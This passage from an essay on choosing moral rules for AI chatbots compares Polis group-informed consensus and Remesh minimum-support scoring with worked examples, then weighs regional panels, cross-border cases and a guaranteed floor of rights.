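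Part of that gap is noise, because with an average of about 32 judgments per dilemma, even a model that perfectly matched an evenly split public would typically be about ten points out. But chance alone can't explain a gap of 34 points. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of those they mentioned, compared with 35% for people. Giving the models sets of values drawn from people's explanations improved the match by 64%. The forum's users are volunteers, though, so their disagreements may differ from those of any country's population.

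### Only what every group supports

An organiser can look for statements that all sides accept instead of reporting a disagreement. The Polis software does this with *group-informed consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Anthropic's study calls the same measure group-aware consensus. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents the software as a way to extend deliberation to many people by mapping their opinions.

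The Computational Democracy Project, which created Polis, estimates how likely a random member of a group is to agree with a statement as:

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The extra numbers prevent a few votes from producing an extreme result. If only one member of a group has voted and agrees, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. If nobody has voted, it is 1/2.

Suppose each side of the evenly split population has 100 people, and all of them vote. If everyone on one side and no one on the other agrees that "A doctor must never hide a fatal diagnosis", the statement gets 101/102 from the first side and 1/102 from the second, for a score of about 0.01. If 80 people on each side agree that "Doctors should ask patients in advance how much they want to know", that statement scores about 0.63. Average agreement would be 50% for the first statement and 80% for the second.

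The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.11 with ten, so organisers can't compare scores between discussions with different numbers of groups. Remesh, the platform behind Global Dialogues, instead uses the lowest support in any group, which would be 80% in all three cases.

Both methods give a small group as much power to block a statement as a large one. This is similar to weighting cultures equally, except that Polis groups people by how they vote. Equal blocking power can protect a minority from the majority, but it can also let a few people preserve an injustice against many. For example, if one group owns all the land and the other wants a share, requiring both to agree will leave ownership unchanged.

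The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* also acknowledges doubt about whether Polis measures a population's opinions or helps people develop a consensus. Participants may see results during the discussion, so their votes can influence one another. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that the technologists behind Polis are also producing a particular idea of democracy. The points of agreement are a good place to start writing rules, but an organiser who publishes only those overstates how much people agree.

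### A panel for each region

Where people disagree, separate panels could make separate rules. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle supports this for local matters, because people elsewhere have little or nothing at stake. Regional panels can also work in local languages and ask about dilemmas that people there face.

In the three-country example, a single rule chosen by counting each person equally would permit the act everywhere, and 66.5% of people would live under a rule they agree with. If each country followed its own majority, the large one would permit the act and the other two would forbid it. The share of people living under a rule they agree with would then rise to 75.5%.

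The change would be a net gain, satisfying 19.5% of the combined population, who disagreed with the single rule, and disappointing 10.5%, who agreed with it. Almost all of those who lose out are the 40% of people in the middle country who approve of the act. They are part of the majority across the three countries but a minority in their own country.

For some minorities, the local majority is the main danger. A gay person in a conservative region or an atheist in a devout one may have more sympathisers abroad than nearby. If such people make up a tenth of the population everywhere, they will be outvoted on every regional panel, however the organiser draws the boundaries. A minority that lives mostly in one place could have its own panel, but that panel would have dissenters too.

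Regional panels also give no answer when an act crosses a border. Suppose a company in the large country uses a chatbot to write political messages for voters in the small one, and the large country's panel permits this but the small country's forbids it. Following the large country's panel would leave the voters unprotected, while following the small country's would let one country restrict what people in another may write. The organiser needs a rule for which panel decides, and the two panels may disagree about that too.

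Brighouse and Fleurbaey think many issues now have worldwide consequences, so their principle supports some form of world government as well as local autonomy. This suggests dividing panel questions by who bears the consequences. A regional panel could decide how a chatbot should address elders, while a panel drawn from all the countries involved would consider messages sent across borders. Some questions would be hard to classify, such as how a family should treat a daughter who wants to leave.

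### A floor that no panel may override

If the act in the example were beating people who leave their religion, few defenders of panels would accept 66.5% approval as a reason to allow it. One response is to guarantee a minimum set of rights that apply whatever a global or regional panel concludes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that rights and democracy have the same basis, although people often see such a floor as a limit on democracy. What a woman believes, where she lives and whether anyone may beat her are overwhelmingly her own concern, so under their principle the power to decide belongs to her. Other people gain a say as her actions begin to affect them, which is why freedom of movement doesn't include a right to harm others.

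But whoever chooses the floor of rights could remove any disputed question from the panel by calling one side of it a right. Both sides of the abortion debate already appeal to rights. If a company's staff write the list of rights, they decide the most important questions before the panel meets. If a panel writes it instead, the floor depends on the majority it is meant to restrain. The organiser would also have to decide again who sits on that panel and how to count their votes.

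The example of the departing monarch offers a partial reply, because it shows that a guarantee can make later decisions fairer even if nobody voted for it. The reply is strongest for rights that people need in order to take part at all, such as safety from violence, freedom to speak and freedom to leave. Someone who fears a beating for her answer cannot give an honest one, so a panel that voted to allow such beatings would undermine its own later verdicts. The reply is much weaker for rights whose meaning is disputed.

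So there is a good case for a short floor of rights, and a weaker one for a long list that settles most moral disagreements in advance. The organiser should publish the floor before recruiting anyone, say who wrote it, and let members object to it. If most of a regional panel rejects one of the rights, the organiser can report that result in full and keep the right in force, because the people it protects may include some who were too frightened to join the panel.
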